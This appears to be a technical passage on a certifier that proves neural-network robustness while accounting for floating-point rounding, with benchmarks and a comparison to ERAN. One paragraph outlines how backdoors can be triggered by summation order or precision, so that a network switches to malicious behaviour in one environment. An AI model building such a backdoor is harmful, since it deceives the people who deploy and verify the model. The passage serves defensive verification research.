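Let z be the exact vector that enters a layer and z + d the computed one. Suppose that ‖z‖ ≤ r and ‖d‖ ≤ D. Apart from the terms η, the computed matrix product equals (W + ΔW)(z + d) for some matrix ΔW whose entries are at most γ times those of |W|, the matrix of absolute values. Subtracting the exact product gives

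(W + ΔW)(z + d) − Wz = Wd + ΔW(z + d).

The term Wd is the earlier deviation after it passes through the layer, and its length is at most ‖W‖D. The other term is this layer's rounding error, with length at most γ‖|W|‖(r + D). This bound uses the norm of |W| because rounding errors can have any sign, so they may not cancel even where the products do.

Adding the bias b rounds once more. This replaces γ with the slightly larger κ = γ + u(1 + γ) and contributes u‖b‖. ReLU does not round and cannot increase the distance between two vectors. The bound on the deviation after the layer is therefore

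D′ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r + u‖b‖ + τ.

The factor multiplying D amplifies the earlier deviation, and the remaining terms are new error. The number τ collects the η terms and is about 6 × 10⁻⁴² for a float32 layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons.

The recurrence starts from D = 0, because the network receives its input exactly. The bound r on the norms of the exact vectors follows a simpler rule, r′ = ‖W‖r + ‖b‖. It starts from ‖x‖ + ε, so it holds for every input in the ball.

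For example, let a layer with 784 inputs have ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 5 and no bias, and let r = 10. In float32, κ ≈ 4.68 × 10⁻⁵, so rounding can change the layer's output by at most κ × 5 × 10, or about 0.0023. A second layer with 128 inputs and the same norms has κ ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, so it adds about 0.0004 and the bound becomes 0.0027. In float16, the bound after the first layer is about 23, which is too large for a useful certificate because the layer's exact output has a length of at most 10.

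For an input with 3,072 values in float16, γ is about 3.5, so the error bound exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the products. Murray's certifier rejects any network that has a layer with n · u ≥ 1. For this input size n · u is 1.5, so it rejects the CIFAR-10 network in float16. It accepts the other networks in float16 but certifies none of their test inputs.

The recurrence assumes activations that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, absolute value and a piecewise linear version of tanh. The usual implementations of tanh and sigmoid do round, and Murray expects them to add one more term to the bound.

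### Ruling out overflow

The rounding model fails if any result, including an intermediate one, exceeds the largest number in the format, which is 65,504 for float16 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for float32. In float16, 60,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 should give 50,000, but the first addition overflows to infinity.

The certifier therefore bounds the sum of the absolute values of the products, which no partial sum can exceed in exact arithmetic. For a neuron with weight row w, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to

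S = ‖w‖ · (r + D).

The layer is safe if, for every row, the sum of S(1 + γ), the largest absolute bias and a tiny term for results near zero is below the largest number in the format. Murray also requires each product to stay in range, but the condition on S already ensures this.

The bound on S uses D because the vector that enters the layer is the computed one, which may be longer than the exact one. But D is valid only if the earlier layers did not overflow. The certifier avoids circular reasoning by working forward through the layers. It checks a layer for overflow, computes that layer's deviation bound, and uses the bound in the next layer's overflow check. In Murray's experiments, all networks passed these checks comfortably in float32 and float64.

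### The floating-point certificate

In the last layer, the certifier needs the deviation of the margin between two outputs i and j. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the corresponding weight rows, and there are no biases, the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most

E = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · D + κ · ‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖ · (r + D),

apart from a minute term. The deviation D that enters the layer affects both outputs, so part of its effect cancels in the difference wᵢ − wⱼ. The computer rounds the two outputs separately, and those errors may add up.

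The certifier computes E twice. E_ctr starts the recurrences from ‖x‖ and covers only the centre of the ball, where the network has run. E_ball starts from ‖x‖ + ε and covers every input in the ball. Writing m for the exact margin and m̂ for the computed one, we have for any x′ within ε of x

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball ≥ m(x) − Lε − E_ball ≥ m̂(x) − E_ctr − Lε − E_ball.

The inequality with L holds only for the exact network. The argument therefore has to pass from the computed margin at x to the exact one, and back to a computed margin at x′, and each passage costs an error bound. The certificate is valid if

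m̂(x) − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0

for every competing class.

Leaving out either error would be unsound. In the example from the first section, the margin is 1.2, L is 3 and ε is 0.35, which leaves 1.2 − 3 × 0.35 = 0.15. Suppose both errors are 0.08. The exact margin at x may then be only 1.12. It can fall by 1.05 to 0.07 at x′, where rounding can lower the computed margin to −0.01 and so change the predicted class. A certificate that subtracted only one error would have 0.07 left and would wrongly accept the input, while one that subtracted both would get −0.01 and reject it.

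L may be a global constant or a local one valid on the ball. The conclusion covers every x′ that the format can represent, and the deployed network cannot receive any other input. The check rejected all the counterexamples, including those for the altered networks. It certified no inputs on the altered networks at the standard radii, because their large intermediate values increase E.

### What the certificate costs

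Murray ran the check on six networks, using the complete test set for each. Three are the earlier image networks. Two were trained on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters with 62 classes in one version (ByClass) and 47 in the other (Balanced). The sixth classifies particle collisions in the HIGGS dataset from 28 measurements. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the certifier accepts. The last column uses extra measurements in float64, which are explained below.

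| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is less than a quarter of a percentage point on MNIST but 27 points on CIFAR-10. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST ByClass network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses just over one point.

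Murray attributes the difference mainly to the size of the input relative to the radius ε. Without biases, the new rounding error in each layer grows in proportion to the length of the input, while the allowance for perturbations, Lε, grows in proportion to ε. Rounding therefore matters more, relative to the perturbation, when the input is long and the radius is small. EMNIST ByClass inputs have a length of about 10.6, which is 35 times the radius, and the rounding terms are on average 0.08 times as large as Lε. CIFAR-10 inputs have a length of about 29.2, which is 207 times the radius, and the rounding terms are 1.09 times as large as Lε, so the check subtracts more for rounding than for the perturbation.

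Rounding also depends on the number of inputs. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs instead of 784, so the factor γ in its first layer is about four times as large. This probably helps explain why the ratio of rounding to Lε rises by a factor of 14 between the two networks, while the ratio of input length to radius rises by a factor of only 6.

Width had a smaller effect. For HIGGS networks, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as width increased from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer. With float64 measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

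### Measuring the deviation in float64

The recurrence assumes the worst case in every layer, so its bound can greatly exceed the actual deviation. Before deployment, a certifier can also run the network in float64, which represents every float32 weight exactly. It then measures the distance between the float32 and float64 vectors in the last hidden layer at x, and adds the deviation bound of the float64 run. By the triangle inequality, the sum is an upper bound on the float32 deviation at x. Using this sum in E_ctr raised the certified rate on CIFAR-10 from 18.90 to 30.14 per cent.

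A measurement at x cannot directly bound the deviation at other inputs, but it can improve the bounds r on the exact vectors. Without biases, the worst-case r after several layers is

(‖x‖ + ε) · P,

where P is the product of the layers' norms. The real vector at x is usually much shorter than ‖x‖ · P. The certifier can replace the worst-case r with

(length of the float64 vector at x) + ε · P + (float64 deviation bound),

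because moving x by ε moves the exact vector by at most ε · P. On CIFAR-10, the factor P then multiplies a radius of 0.141 instead of an input length of about 29. This gives the rate of 32.95 per cent in the table.

In float64, the rounding terms are so small that every input certified in exact arithmetic also passed the floating-point check. The counterexamples at radii near 10⁻¹⁶ show that the terms are still needed for soundness.

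### Comparison with ERAN

Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume both the network and the verifier compute with real numbers. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that allows for rounding in networks of this size. ERAN's DeepPoly analysis uses linear relaxation and adds a rounding error to each product. The next table gives verified robust accuracy in per cent, with float64 measurements for the Lipschitz check in float32.

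| Network | Lipschitz check, exact | Lipschitz check, float32 | ERAN, exact | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN does better than the Lipschitz check in exact arithmetic but much worse once both allow for float32 rounding. Murray explains that his method adds a single error to each margin, while ERAN's errors compound across the width and depth of the network. His certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, and ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

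The comparison has several limits. ERAN certifies changes measured in the maximum norm, so Murray gave it the largest box that fits inside his Euclidean ball. This makes ERAN's task easier and its guarantee weaker. ERAN's own float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five networks, so he used a modified version that runs the analysis in float64 and adds float32 errors only to the products. This version underestimates the error of float32 additions, which favours ERAN but makes its certificates unsound for float32.

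The choice of networks favours the Lipschitz check. The check uses a product of norms, and all the networks were trained with GloRo, which keeps that product small. This may partly explain the large gap on Fashion-MNIST in exact arithmetic. The results therefore don't show which method would do better on networks trained in other ways.

Other verifiers that allow for rounding have worked only on smaller networks. Murray mentions a mixed-integer method tested on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and a benchmark with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, on which program verifiers solved few instances.

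### Different deployment environments

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of the operations can change the result. In float32, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. Libraries order the operations for speed, and the order can differ between processors and software versions.

An attacker can exploit such differences. Murray reports that since 2025 researchers have planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, for example by its order of summation or its precision. Such a backdoor could use a neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The neuron outputs 0 in one environment and 1 in another, and later layers can use that value to switch between normal and malicious behaviour. The exact network always computes 1, so a verifier that analyses only the exact network checks only one of the two behaviours.

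The deviation bound covers both orders. For three terms, γ is about 3 × 2⁻²⁴ and the absolute values sum to about 2²⁵, so the neuron's output can deviate by up to about 6. A margin that depends strongly on this neuron would then fail the check. The float64 measurements don't restrict the certificate to one order either, because they only bound quantities of the exact network, and E_ball covers every order at the other inputs.

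The bound assumes that the computer forms the ordinary products and adds them in the stated format, so it does not cover implementations that use a different algorithm, such as Winograd convolution, which combines inputs before multiplying them. Winograd convolution, one of the five implementations that Jia and Rinard attacked, is faster but has larger rounding errors. Murray also leaves operations that merge several steps and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

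A certifier often cannot tell which algorithm will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough detail about the implementation. The few studies that verify implementations therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and apply software verification tools. The program specifies the operations and their order, but the compiler and processor must preserve them.

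Software also differs in how it handles subnormal numbers, the numbers closest to zero, which a format stores with fewer digits. Some software replaces them with 0 to save time. Murray found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow does this in float32 and float64 and offers no supported way to turn it off, so he ran his experiments with a simple program that performs the operations one by one.

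Replacing very small numbers with 0 can change the prediction of the network from the previous section, whose outputs are wx and −wx. Its weight w is 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest positive float32 number with full precision. At x = −0.5, the outputs are −2⁻¹²⁷ and 2⁻¹²⁷, so the network predicts the second class. If the software replaces both outputs with 0, they tie, and a rule that picks the first of equal outputs gives the first class.

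To cover software that replaces subnormal results with 0, the certifier can raise the absolute error it allows for each operation from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶ and apply it to additions as well. The software may also replace subnormal inputs with 0, so the recurrence starts from a deviation of 2⁻¹²⁶ times the square root of the number of inputs instead of 0. For a sum of 784 products, the new absolute term is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which makes no practical difference to ordinary networks. The certificate is then valid whether or not the software keeps subnormal numbers, provided that no weight or bias is subnormal. Murray derives this extension on paper and has not yet proved it in Rocq.

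Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks, which compute with low-precision integers, to avoid floating-point errors. Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so the order of summation doesn't affect the result. But converting a trained network to integers changes the function it computes, so a certificate for the original network does not automatically carry over. The quantised network is also discontinuous. If it stores a value in steps of 0.01, moving that value from 0.0049 to 0.0051 changes the stored value by 0.01. A Lipschitz certificate would again need a separate bound on the deviation, and the steps are much larger than in floating point. Murray notes that existing methods for bounding the difference between a network and its quantised version assume real arithmetic for both.

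Hardware that multiplies in float16 but adds in float32 may be easier to certify than pure float16. The product of two float16 numbers has at most 22 significant binary digits, so float32 can hold it exactly. If the additions follow the standard float32 rules, the error factor for 784 products falls from 0.47 to less than 5 × 10⁻⁵, and rounding the final sum back to float16 adds a relative error of at most about 0.0005. Murray suggests certifying this hardware as future work, because that would extend sound certification to the formats with the largest rounding errors, and notes that the error analysis already exists.
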